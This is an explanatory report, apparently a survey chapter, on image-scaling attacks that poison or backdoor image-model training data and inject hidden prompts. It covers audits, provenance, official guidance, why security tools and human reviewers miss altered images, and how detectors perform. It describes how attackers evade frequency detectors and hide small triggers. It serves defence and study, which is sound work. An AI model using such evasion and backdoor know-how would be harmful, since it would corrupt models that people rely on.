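An audit of a data supplier can establish who has access to the pictures, how the supplier vets its workers and how often its labels are wrong. These checks make tampering harder for a dishonest worker. They help less if the supplier unknowingly bought or scraped pictures that had already been altered.

Auditors usually inspect a sample, so they can easily miss a small number of poisoned images. The T-shirt backdoor described earlier used 20 altered pictures in a training set of 14,041. An auditor who opened 500 pictures at random would have about a 52% chance of seeing at least one of the altered ones. Even then, it would look like an ordinary photograph with a plausible label.

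A company can protect itself more simply when it already owns the pictures. It can hash them before sending them to a labelling contractor, keep its own copies, and accept only the labels in return. The contractor then cannot alter the training images, but can still return wrong labels. This does not protect against pictures altered before the company acquired them.

### Waiting periods and agreement between websites

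Some collections have no trusted original to hash. Wikipedia, for example, changes constantly, and developers train on complete copies that it publishes twice a month. Moderators remove most vandalism, but an edit made just before an article is copied can remain in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about 30 minutes, when Wikipedia would copy an article. They estimated, without making any test edits, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate ignores limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts.

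Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each copy back while moderators reviewed edits. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would have raised the share of malicious edits that moderators caught from 50% to 90%. These figures reflect how quickly Wikipedia edits are normally corrected, so they can't be applied to altered pictures, because a moderator has little reason to remove a photograph that looks right. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for any change that looks valid to a person and affects only what a machine learns.

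One proposed defense for general web crawls is to trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. How well this works against an image-scaling attack depends on what counts as the same picture. If copies must match exactly, an altered version of a popular photograph will be rejected, but so will many harmless copies that websites have recompressed. If the system accepts copies that look alike, the altered version may pass because the untouched copies count as matches.

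### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 NIST guide, which is voluntary, recommends many of the same controls. Vassilev and colleagues advise dataset providers to publish cryptographic hashes and users to verify them, as a basic check against hijacked domains. Against targeted poisoning, they recommend restricting access to training data, cleaning and validating it, and keeping evidence of its origin and integrity. They also note that a dataset made of links to other people's servers doesn't fit the usual idea of a company's security perimeter.

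For poisoning that damages a model's general accuracy, Vassilev and colleagues suggest cleaning a dataset first and then protecting it with integrity checks. The same order makes sense for altered images, because a hash computed after cleaning won't certify a picture that has been removed. But the altered images have to be found first, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting poisoned data in a large training set may be very difficult. Their discussion of poisoning and supply-chain attacks doesn't mention image resizing, so a developer could follow this advice closely without checking how each picture looks when resized to the model's input size.

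In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners issued guidance called *AI Data Security*. It is intended for federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the partners. The guidance's stated aim is to keep the data behind AI systems secure, trustworthy and resistant to tampering.

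Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), lists the three main risks in the guidance as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually becomes different from its training data. An image-scaling attack belongs under maliciously modified data, but none of these headings specifically covers changes that the developer's own software makes to a picture after storage. Alston & Bird also advise companies to audit their existing AI projects, which would be a good time to check how each project resizes its images.

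Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies require provenance and integrity controls earlier, while developers are creating datasets and models. This would shorten the time in which someone could replace a file unnoticed. For example, if the maintainers of COYO-700M had hashed each picture as they collected it, users could have detected replacements made before the dataset's release. An earlier hash wouldn't have revealed that a picture was already altered when the maintainers first downloaded it.

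### Tracing and removing altered images

Provenance can narrow down who might have poisoned a picture, even if it can't show that a picture is safe. If a team finds an altered picture in LAION-400M and its records show that the picture came from a domain that supplied 5,000 others, the team can check those before the remaining 400 million or so. With a commercial supplier, the records may identify one batch and the few workers who handled it. The prospect of being traced may also deter a contractor or employee, who has more to lose than an anonymous website owner.

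Records can also help investigators find a replaced file. To look for past attacks, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. Either change alone is common and usually innocent, but looking for both leaves a short list to investigate. When they compared the images perceptually, the only such domain they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

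These benefits depend on someone first noticing a problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the responsible training samples. Provenance records could then connect those samples to a supplier, an account or a website. That may still not identify the attacker, who could have used a false name, uploaded the pictures to an innocent person's site or spread them over many domains.

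Deleting the pictures from the dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without them, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A checkpoint is safe to reuse only if it was saved before training first used the altered pictures, so the team needs a record of when each batch of data entered training.

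## Why do security scanners and human reviewers pass them?

Most organisations run tools that protect their computers and networks, and some also have people look at the pictures. The tools search for known malware, malformed files, hidden programs, intruders and unusual traffic. They usually miss an attack image because it is a valid picture that arrives by a permitted route and runs no code. Human reviewers sometimes notice one, depending on the scaling ratio and the resizing method.

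### From the firewall to the activity log

A firewall allows or blocks connections according to rules about addresses, ports and protocols. A crawler that collects training images has to reach ordinary websites, so the rules must allow its requests, and the attack image arrives in the reply to one of them. Some firewalls also inspect content, but most web traffic is encrypted, so they can examine the image only if the company decrypts the traffic first. Even then, they scan mainly for malware and exploit code. A firewall can also block domains with a bad reputation, but an attacker who buys an expired domain listed in a dataset may get one with a clean record.

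Antivirus software compares files with byte patterns from known malware and watches what programs do when they run. An attack image contains no program, and its bytes depend on the two pictures used to make it, so two attack images need not share any pattern. Some products open suspicious files on an isolated machine to see what happens, but in this case a viewer would display a sheep. When security staff talk of malicious images, they usually mean files that exploit a bug in the software that opens them, whereas an image-scaling attack needs that software to work correctly.

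Endpoint software, which monitors individual computers, might detect the tools an insider uses. Trail of Bits published a free program called Anamorpher that produces attack images for three common resizing methods, and a company could treat its presence on a labeller's computer as a warning. But the insider can prepare the images at home. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US research non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that some attack preparation is difficult to prevent because attackers can do it offline.

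File-format validation checks that a file matches its declared format. A PNG file must begin with a fixed sequence of eight bytes, include its width, height and colour format, and have a checksum for each block of data. Any ordinary image library writes these correctly, whatever the picture shows. The altered version of the earlier eight-pixel row (0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200) is as valid as the original, because 0 and 200 are both legal pixel values.

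Validators often also limit a picture's dimensions, to guard against small files that expand until they exhaust memory. Pillow's default warning applies above about 89 million pixels, and a 1,792 by 1,792 picture has only 3.2 million. A much lower limit would hinder the attack. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking them at all. For a model with a 224-pixel input, a limit of 448 pixels per side would keep the scaling ratio to 2 or less but would also reject most photographs.

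Content disarm goes further than validation: the software takes a file apart, keeps only what belongs in a file of that type, and builds a new one. This removes macros from documents and stray data from pictures. Cloudflare (2023) describes a flaw called Acropalypse, in which screenshot editors left pieces of the original picture in a cropped file, after the marker that ends the image. Rebuilding the file would remove those pieces, since they aren't part of the cropped image.

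*Downscaling Attack and Defense* describes an image-scaling attack as a form of steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another. Here the concealed message consists entirely of ordinary pixel values, which the software has to keep. Rebuilding a PNG as another PNG preserves every value. Some steganography uses only the last binary digit of each value, so software can destroy the message by changing values by 1. The same change to an attack image would turn a planted black pixel from 0 to 1, which makes no visible difference. Converting the file to a heavily compressed JPEG is more likely to damage the hidden picture.

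Access control stops more attackers than any of these. An outsider who can't write to the training store can't alter the pictures in it. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in ATLAS, gives two ways for poisoned data to get in: through the supply chain, or after an attacker gains access to the system. Access control addresses the second, but in the first, the company's own crawler or staff bring the picture in with full permission. An insider may have permission too, and requiring a second person to approve each change only shows another reviewer the same harmless-looking picture. Access control also works best before any pictures are altered. ATLAS lists poisoned training data among the ways attackers keep a foothold, and resetting every password after a break-in would leave the altered pictures in place.

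Activity monitoring records who did what and raises an alert when something looks unusual. The T-shirt backdoor described earlier needed 20 altered pictures in a set of 14,041, and a labeller who saves hundreds of files a day could replace 20 without standing out. Labellers rarely need to change a picture's pixels, so a company would do better to raise an alert whenever anyone overwrites an accepted picture, whatever the new version looks like. Like a hash, this alert would miss alterations made before the company accepted the picture.

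### Why vulnerability management fits poorly

Companies also use scanners to compare their installed software with lists of known flaws, and then replace flawed versions with corrected ones. The main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number and identifies the affected products. Acropalypse fits this process well because it has a number, CVE-2023-21036, and the fault lay in how particular editing tools saved files, which their makers could correct.

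An image-scaling attack doesn't need a faulty component. A bilinear function that computes each new pixel from its nearest neighbours works as documented and causes no trouble when a program enlarges a picture. The danger comes from combining a narrow kernel, a large picture, a small fixed input and a review that takes place before resizing. An entry in the list would have to identify a product at fault, which could be the imaging library, the framework that set the default or the training program that relied on it.

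The attack appears to have no CVE entry or formal vendor advisory. In its September newsletter, Trail of Bits (2025) described its image-scaling demonstrations alongside a colleague's method for bypassing integrity checks in Signal, Slack and other programs by tampering with their snapshot files. The newsletter gives a CVE number for the snapshot tampering, CVE-2025-55305, but none for the image-scaling attack.

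A scanner that matches versions against known flaws has no entry for flagging torchvision 0.16 for this weakness, for example, even though that version leaves tensors exposed by default.

According to Daily Security Review, a trade outlet, Google responded to the 2025 demonstrations by arguing that the attack required non-default settings. AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, which summarises press coverage, likewise reports that Google didn't class it as a vulnerability in the default configuration. Both accounts are second-hand. The argument is reasonable for the theft of calendar data, which depended on a tool that approved every action without asking. It is much weaker for training, where the default setting often exposes a pipeline.

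Huawei Cloud's *Model Attack Based on Sample Preprocessing*, a product documentation page, is the closest thing to a vendor notice. It explains the 2019 attack by Xiao and colleagues. The page is useful to developers who read it, but a scanner can't act on it because it describes an attack method rather than a fault in a particular product.

MITRE's ATLAS suits the problem better because it catalogues techniques and doesn't require a faulty product. *Poison Training Data* covers any change to data or labels that plants a weakness in the trained model, including poisoning that leaves the labels correct. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers releasing such data for others to download. *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* includes instructions hidden in an image's pixels, which is close to what Trail of Bits did. The definitions of the two poisoning entries don't mention resizing, so a team that used them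 would know to worry about poisoned images but might never check its resizing settings.

MITRE also publishes D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that connects attack techniques to "artifacts", the files, processes and traffic that defenders can protect or monitor. MITRE lists no artifacts yet for either poisoning entry and invites contributions, so a security team that normally starts from D3FEND would find no file or process to watch.

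### What people notice at full size

Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people from a range of professions could see the hidden picture. Each participant received three attack images for each of five ranges of scaling ratio, from 2 up to 10. For each image, they chose what they could see from three classes (the source picture's, the hidden picture's and an unrelated one) and could choose more than one. The attack counted as successful if a participant chose only the source picture's class.

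Participants missed most attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. But they spotted the hidden class every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, whose kernels widen with the ratio.

The researchers also measured the damage to the full-size picture with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is higher when two pictures are more alike. For 8-bit images the formula is

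PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixel values. Quiring and colleagues took a value above 25 decibels (dB) as a strong match and counted an attack below 15 dB as a failure. A simple case shows how quickly the attacker's position improves. Suppose nearest-neighbour scaling reads one pixel per block, and the attacker changes each of those pixels by 100 and leaves the rest alone.

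| Scaling ratio | Share of pixels changed | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 2,500 | 14.2 dB |
| 4 | 1/16 | 625 | 20.2 dB |
| 5 | 1/25 | 400 | 22.1 dB |
| 8 | 1/64 | 156 | 26.2 dB |
| 10 | 1/100 | 100 | 28.1 dB |

This attack fails the test at a ratio of 2 and passes comfortably at 8. The measured values for OpenCV and TensorFlow followed the same trend, rising above 25 dB at large ratios.

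The list of classes named the hidden object, a hint that a reviewer checking pictures labelled "sheep" for mistakes wouldn't have. But the test counted only whether people recognised the hidden class, so a participant who saw odd speckles but couldn't make out a wolf would have counted as deceived. A careful reviewer might reject a picture for the speckles alone. The sample was also small, with three images per range. Each image hid a picture of a different class. A small trigger or a faint blend changes an image much less, so people would probably miss many of those at lower ratios.

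The reviewer's screen can also hide the attacker's changes. A labelling tool might display a picture 1,792 pixels wide in a window 600 pixels wide. If the browser smooths the picture as it shrinks it, the altered pixels blend into their surroundings, and the reviewer sees a cleaner picture than the file contains. The model receives a different picture from this preview, and a reviewer could inspect that one separately.

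Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, studied a different situation, in which people look for the cause of a known problem. They recruited students and staff in computing fields through departmental mailing lists and classes. Of 129 responses, 78 met their criteria. Participants read that a model was bad at telling cats from dogs. They received a description of its layers and some of its training images, then ranked the possible causes. They didn't train or run the model.

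Every training image in this part of the survey was an attack image. The researchers had chosen contrasting pairs of pictures, which made the altered pixels easier to see than a careful attacker would allow. Participants tended to correctly suspect the training images, giving them an average rank of 1.78, where 1 meant most likely, compared with 2.11 for the training settings and 2.36 for the choice of model. But when explaining their choices, only two of the 78 wrote that someone had tampered with the images, and five more mentioned noise.

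That detection rate of about 3% may be too low. Some participants complained that the dogs had too many cat features, or the cats too many dog features. Kelly and colleagues didn't count these complaints as noticing an attack, but the people who made them may have seen part of the hidden picture and had no better explanation for it. Afterwards, 38 participants said they had considered an attack, but the researchers had already told them about it, so hindsight may have influenced their answers.

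The researchers then explained how image-scaling attacks work, described the telltale dots and gave participants a quiz with three attack images and four harmless ones. On average, participants marked 57% of the attack images and 37% of the harmless ones. About 54% of the marked images were therefore attack images, compared with the 43% expected from marking at random. Participants who had only just heard of the attack found more of the attack images than those who already knew about it, but they also marked more of the harmless ones.

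Rates like these would be unworkable on a real dataset. At these rates, reviewers checking the 14,041 training images of the T-shirt experiment would find 11 of the 20 altered images and wrongly reject about 5,200 harmless ones. Reviewers who didn't expect nearly half of the images to be altered might raise fewer false alarms, but would probably also miss more altered images.

The participants' inexperience limits what the survey can show about professionals. They averaged 3.3 years of computer science and less than five months of work in industry. About 92% had some college education but no degree, though that percentage matches a group of 127, which apparently includes people whose other answers the researchers excluded. The survey also had no comparison group that saw only clean images, and some people might have complained of noise or odd-looking dogs in those too.

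### Do the attacks really escape conventional security?

Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* claims that conventional checks on uploaded content may miss instructions that appear only after resizing. The article bases this on how such checks work and reports no test of them. The reasoning is sound for tools that examine only the file, since nothing in the file is irregular. Other ordinary security measures still help. Access restrictions and alerts on overwritten pictures can stop an intruder or a contractor, who would otherwise be well placed to make the attack work.

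A company that recompresses or resizes every incoming picture to save storage may also disturb the altered pixels by accident. It can't rely on this, because an attacker who learns about the step may design the picture for the intake resize. The stored copy would then show the wolf, though, and anyone who opened it could see that the label was wrong.

Hiding the poison helps an attacker only if someone inspects the pictures. One person looking at one picture a second would need about 158 years to see the five billion listed in LAION-5B. An attacker who targets such a collection may not need to hide anything from human reviewers, because they are unlikely to see an openly altered picture. The image-scaling attack is more useful against smaller collections that people check, such as a set of road signs, and against companies that inspect samples of what they buy.

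### Reported cases since 2020

In August 2020, Konrad Rieck told TU Braunschweig that nobody had reported an attack using the technique, which researchers had published only recently. He told BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where he is a fellow, that such attacks "can become a real threat", and gave the example of doctored traffic signs in a self-driving system's training data.

No confirmed case of poisoning through image scaling seems to have become public since then. The 2025 attacks on Gemini and other products worked on live services, but they came from security researchers and targeted models that were already trained.

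Tecnobits' *Orders in a photo* reports that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the 2025 technique in the real world. The article is a weak source for this claim because it may have merged two separate stories about Gemini. It says the researchers disclosed the problem through Mozilla's 0Din programme, which Trail of Bits' own article doesn't mention.

The lack of reports is some evidence that the attack is rare, but attacks may also go unnoticed, because companies usually discover a breach through an alert or visible damage. An altered picture is unlikely to set off an alert, and if a backdoored model misreads a stop sign, the owner may assume it was an ordinary error and never examine the training pictures.

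## How can altered images be detected before they are resized?

Software can compute how an image will look after resizing, before any model trains on it, and so detect alterations that a reviewer overlooks. A team that knows its resizing method and output size can look for two signs of an attack. Spatial detectors compare pixel values to find content that changes when the image shrinks, while frequency detectors search for the regular grid that altered pixels form in the full-size file.

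Quiring gives several reasons to look for altered images, even though a safer resizing method would stop the attack without anyone having to find them. The publisher of a dataset may want to know whether it contains any, and a company may want to trace whoever planted them. Some commercial systems don't let a customer change the resizing step. Area scaling, a safer method, also takes longer than the methods it would replace, so a single check may suit a time-critical system better.

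### Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again

The simplest check shrinks a picture exactly as the training program would, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back blurred but recognisable, whereas an altered one comes back as a different image, such as a wolf where the original showed a sheep.

The altered row of eight pixels from earlier (0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200) shows how large the difference can be. A method that reads one pixel in four shrinks the row to 0, 0, and enlarging that gives eight black pixels. Six of the eight differ from the altered row by 200, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 6 × 200² / 8 = 30,000. This gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 3.4 dB, a very poor match.

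An ordinary row might have gradually changing brightness values, such as 190, 195, 200, 205, 210, 205, 200, 195. The same method shrinks it to 190, 210, and enlarging it again gives four pixels of 190 followed by four of 210. The MSE is 87.5 and the PSNR is 28.7 dB. A detector that flagged anything below 15 dB, for example, would catch the altered row and pass the ordinary one.

PSNR compares each pixel only with its counterpart. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, also takes account of patterns:

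SSIM(A, B) = (2μAμB + c₁)(2σAB + c₂) / ((μA² + μB² + c₁)(σA² + σB² + c₂))

The averages μA and μB give the brightness of the two pictures, and the variances σA² and σB² measure how much the brightness varies within each one. The covariance σAB shows whether they get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Two identical pictures score 1.

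Brightening four pixels with the values 100, 120, 100, 120 by 20 each gives 120, 140, 120, 140. Reversing the original pattern instead gives 120, 100, 120, 100. Every pixel changes by 20 in both cases, so the PSNR is 22.1 dB for each. Without its constants, SSIM is 0.99 for the brightened pixels and −1 for the reversed ones.

### Repairing the pixels that resizing would read

Another spatial check targets the pixels that the resizing method reads, since an attacker has to change those and leave most of the others alone. The software replaces each pixel that the method reads with a typical value from its neighbourhood, such as the median, and compares the result with the original image. Quiring and colleagues designed the filters that make these replacements in 2020 to prevent the attack, and the 2023 study uses them to detect it.

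In the altered row, the neighbours of both black pixels have the value 200, so the filter turns the black pixels back to 200. Only two of the eight pixels change, but the changes are so large that the PSNR between the original and repaired rows is 8.1 dB. In the ordinary row, the filter takes the median of the two nearest unread pixels on each available side, which changes 190 to 197.5 and 210 to 202.5. These changes are small because a pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours, so the PSNR is about 37 dB.

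### Looking for the grid in the spectrum

Frequency detectors use the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. A wave that repeats twice across the row has a frequency of 2, and the strength at frequency 0 is the sum of all the pixels. The strengths for the eight-pixel rows are as follows.

| Repeats across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
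|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched row (all 200) | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered row | 1,200 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The two black pixels add peaks at 2 and 4, both multiples of 2, the number of pixels in the shrunken row. The peaks fall there because the spacing of the planted pixels follows the scaling ratio. If an image will be shrunk from 896 pixels to 224, the attacker plants a pixel in every fourth position, so the pattern repeats 224 times across the picture.

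The spectrum of a whole picture is a two-dimensional grid. In the usual layout, slow changes in brightness appear at the centre and fine detail toward the edges. Quiring gives the positions of the expected peaks as

(cm + k₁ · m′, cn + k₂ · n′)

where cm and cn mark the centre, m′ and n′ are the height and width of the shrunken picture, and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers between −β/2 and β/2. For a reduction from 896 by 896 to 224 by 224, the peaks lie 0, 224 or 448 positions from the centre in each direction, and 448 is the edge of the spectrum. That makes 16 distinct positions. The detector ignores the centre, which is bright in any photograph, and checks the other 15. If the scaling ratio isn't a whole number, smaller peaks appear as well, but the main ones stay close to the predicted positions.

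The 2023 study introduces two tests based on these positions. The first, peak spectrum, averages the strengths in a small window around each expected peak and ranks the average against the rest of the spectrum. A very high rank suggests an attack. The second, peak distance, divides the spectrum into one region per expected peak, finds the strongest point in each region and measures how far it lies from the expected peak. A short average distance suggests an attack.

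The location of the peaks matters because ordinary pictures can have them too. One harmless photograph in the study shows a car's radiator grille, whose evenly spaced bars produce strong peaks. A test that only counts peaks could mistake this photograph for an attack, but the grille's peaks are unlikely to fall on multiples of 224.

### From brightness counts to *Decamouflage*

Xiao and colleagues published the first two detectors along with the 2019 attack. Both shrink and re-enlarge the picture, then convert the original and the re-enlarged version to greyscale and reduce each to a list of 256 numbers. In the histogram test, the list counts the pixels at each brightness from 0 to 255. The detector compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no brightness in common. The altered eight-pixel row has two pixels at 0 and six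 at 200, while its re-enlarged version has eight at 0, so the similarity is 0.32. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.50 for the wolf hidden in the sheep, compared with 0.96 for the untouched sheep.

A histogram doesn't show where the pixels are, so the colour-scattering test calculates the average distance from the centre of the picture for pixels of each brightness. Xiao and colleagues found that both tests usually separated altered pictures from originals, but they tested only attacks that replaced the whole picture.

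Quiring and Rieck applied both tests to their poisoned images in 2020, and neither reliably detected the hidden black square. The square covers so little of the picture that the shrunken and re-enlarged version still matches the original almost everywhere. The tests did better on the clean-label images, in which a faint dog covers the whole picture. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the histogram test detected 94.5% of them and the colour scattering test detected 48.2%.

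Quiring and Rieck showed that an attacker can adapt to the histogram test. They designed a version of the attack that keeps the two histograms alike even though the pictures differ, and it sharply reduced the detection rates of both tests. The poisoning still worked almost as well as before.

*Decamouflage* (2020) combines three tests by majority vote. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again, and measures how much the result differs from the original, using mean squared error (MSE) or the structural similarity index (SSIM). The second applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest in its neighbourhood and so tends to expand dark planted pixels until the hidden image shows. The third counts bright points near the centre of the image's frequency spectrum and flags the image if there is more than one.

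The developers set the thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 attack images in each. The vote classified 99.9% of the test images correctly when the developers used attack images to set the thresholds, and 99.8% when they used only harmless ones. The second figure is more relevant to a company that has never seen an attack. In that case, the vote wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless images.

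The tests are also fast. On a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5 processor, the peak count took an average of 3 milliseconds per picture, the MSE tests took 11, and the slowest SSIM test took 174. At those speeds, one computer could run the peak count on a million pictures in about 50 minutes and the slowest test in about two days.

*Decamouflage* also gives a reason not to worry much about the few attacks it missed. It tested missed images on recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which mostly failed to recognise the hidden picture. Such attacks may be harmless against a deployed model, but the result is less reassuring for poisoning, because a model can learn from a distorted trigger if enough training images share it.

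The developers propose screening training data before use, with thresholds set from about 1,000 pictures the company took itself. They didn't test this on a poisoned dataset. All their attack images replaced the whole picture, so the high accuracy doesn't apply to small triggers.

### The 2023 comparison

The most thorough test so far is Quiring's 2023 study with Andreas Müller and Konrad Rieck. It compared 19 detection methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection with pictures of many sizes. The attacks targeted seven vulnerable set-ups: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. All images were scaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

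The researchers started with 1,000 pairs of source and target images and kept only the attack images that looked like the source at full size and like the target after shrinking. This left 585 attack images for each set-up, to which they added 585 harmless photographs. They used half of each group to set every detector's threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%, and tested the detectors on the other half.

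The table gives the average accuracy of some of the methods over the seven set-ups. In the blend test, the hidden picture had a strength (α) of 0.3, as in the clean-label experiment. The small trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. Because half of the test images were attacks, guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Whole picture replaced | Faint blend | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
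| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median repair, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Targeted patch repair | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 85.2% | 60% or less | 49.8% |
| Shrink and enlarge, SSIM | 76.2% | 60% or less | 49.5% |
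| Shrink and enlarge, colour scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |
| *Decamouflage* peak count | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

Several methods detect a wholly replaced picture almost every time, and the frequency tests also detect the faint blend. This is encouraging for detecting clean-label poisoning, which people are least likely to notice at full size. A weaker blend changes each altered pixel less but leaves the grid of altered pixels in place, so the frequency peaks still appear. The pixel comparisons become less accurate because the changes are closer to the normal differences between neighbouring pixels. The study didn't test blends fainter than 0.3.

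The best measure of the difference depends on the check. SSIM works better than PSNR after median repair (99.8% against 94.3%) but much worse after shrinking and enlarging, probably because shrinking also removes fine texture from harmless photographs and SSIM is sensitive to that loss.

The peak count from *Decamouflage* scored 98.9% in its developers' own test but only 50% here. Since the study reports a false-positive rate of zero for this test, an accuracy of 50% means that it flagged nothing, including the attacks. Quiring's explanation, that harmless pictures can have several natural peaks, doesn't fit these figures because those peaks would cause false alarms. The difference between the studies may come from how each one set up the test. A version with a threshold fitted to the new data reached 76.7%, still far below the tests that use the expected positions.

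The two studies also disagree about PSNR. *Decamouflage* advised against it because its values for harmless and altered pictures overlapped, and recommended MSE instead. But PSNR is only MSE on another scale, so both measures must separate the pictures equally well. For instance, the paper's MSE threshold of 1,715 for the shrink-and-enlarge test is the same as a PSNR threshold of 15.8 dB. Quiring suspects an integer overflow in the *Decamouflage* code. If a program keeps only eight bits of each result, the square of a difference of 200 becomes 64 instead of 40,000, and a large change looks like a small one. In the 2023 results, the two measures performed identically.

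### Why small triggers are harder to find

The black square covers 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the shrunken picture, or about 0.4%. When a detector compares whole pictures, the other 99.6% of the pixels match and hide the difference. This is why most spatial methods scored no better than guessing.

Patch repair reduces the problem by comparing small areas separately. It shrinks both the original picture and a repaired copy, then slides a window over the two results and computes the PSNR at each position. The windows in the study were 44 pixels wide, so the square can fill about 12% of one. The detector then subtracts the lowest PSNR from the average. If most windows score 35 dB and one scores 15, the gap is nearly 20 dB, and the detector raises an alarm. If an attacker replaces the whole picture, every window has a low PSNR and the gap disappears, so patch repair did no better than guessing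 on those attacks. The targeted version detects both kinds of attack because it works on the full-size picture and checks only the pixels that resizing uses.

The accuracy figures overstate how many attacks these detectors catch. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless pictures, accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pictures passed. Peak spectrum had an accuracy of 89.81% and a false-positive rate of 1.07%, so it passed 98.93% of the harmless pictures and must have caught 80.7% of the attacks. The same calculation gives 63% for peak distance and about 54% for targeted patch repair. Quiring writes that the spatial methods detect at least three out of four local attacks, but that figure is their accuracy, and they caught little more than half of the attacks.

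Results also depend on the resizing method. The table shows accuracy on the black square in TensorFlow.

| Resizing method | Peak spectrum | Targeted patch repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Bilinear | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Bicubic | 93.5% | 62.0% |

With a wider kernel, the attacker must change more pixels, which strengthens the peaks. The repair filter must also replace more pixels, which damages harmless images more and makes the comparison less clear. Targeted patch repair did slightly better for nearest-neighbour scaling, the easiest scaling method to attack.

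The trigger's appearance also affects detection. Peak spectrum scored 93.0% on a black circle of 305 pixels and 78.8% on a rainbow-patterned square. If its false-positive rate was again about 1%, it caught 87% of the circles but only 59% of the rainbow squares. The height of a peak depends on the sum of the changes to the planted pixels. A black trigger makes nearly all of them darker, while a multicoloured one makes some darker and others lighter, so the changes partly cancel out. An attacker might choose a multicoloured trigger for other reasons and still make the altered images harder to detect.

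A defender doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance. Calibrating the peak spectrum detector with one of the three triggers and testing it on another changed the results by less than half a percentage point. The detector's threshold comes from harmless images, and the positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the planted pixels, not the shape they form.

These images could also poison a model. After the researchers fine-tuned a VGG19 network on 350 of the images with hidden squares and 2,000 ordinary ones, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on average. They didn't remove the flagged images and train again, so the study measures how well the detectors sort pictures but not how much they protect the finished model.

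### When the attacker knows the detector

In the 2023 study, a frequency test had the highest average accuracy for each kind of alteration, but these tests fail when an attacker designs images to evade them. Quiring attacked each test separately, at several strengths. In this part of the study, a detector that caught no attacks scored about 33%, which implies that two-thirds of the test pictures were attacks.

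| Test and kind of attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack | Attack success after adapting | PSNR of the full-size picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum, whole picture | 99.9% | 33.4% | 72.6% | 17.0 dB |
| Peak spectrum, small trigger | 87.1% | 33.1% | 77.5% | 32.8 dB |
| Peak distance, whole picture | not given for this mix | 37.6% | 90.1% | 16.2 dB |
| Peak distance, small trigger | not given for this mix | 33.0% | 88.6% | 17.3 dB |

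An attacker who replaces the whole picture loses image quality by evading peak spectrum. Complete evasion lowered the match between the altered and source pictures from 23.5 to 17.0 dB, and the images lost brightness and contrast. A small trigger is much easier to hide. Peak spectrum missed practically all images with such a trigger, their quality remained high, and the backdoor worked as often as before.

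Quiring notes that a defender could reverse the threshold against the strongest attack on peak spectrum, raising accuracy for whole-picture attacks from 33.4% to 66.6%. This wouldn't help in practice because the original threshold put attacks and harmless pictures on the same side, so a reversed one would flag both. A detector might do better by flagging unusually weak frequencies as well as unusually strong ones, but the study doesn't test that.

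Ordinary JPEG compression also makes small triggers harder to detect, with no extra effort by the attacker. Peak spectrum caught about 78% of them at quality 90 and about 57% at quality 50, assuming the same mix of test pictures. The backdoor's success rate hardly fell, from 77% to 74%. However, the training and test pictures had gone through the same compression, so the model may have learned a weakened version of the square. A clean square or a physical object might not trigger it as reliably. Compression did far more damage to wholly replaced pictures. At quality 50, only 24% still had the intended effect, and peak spectrum detected nearly all the replaced pictures.

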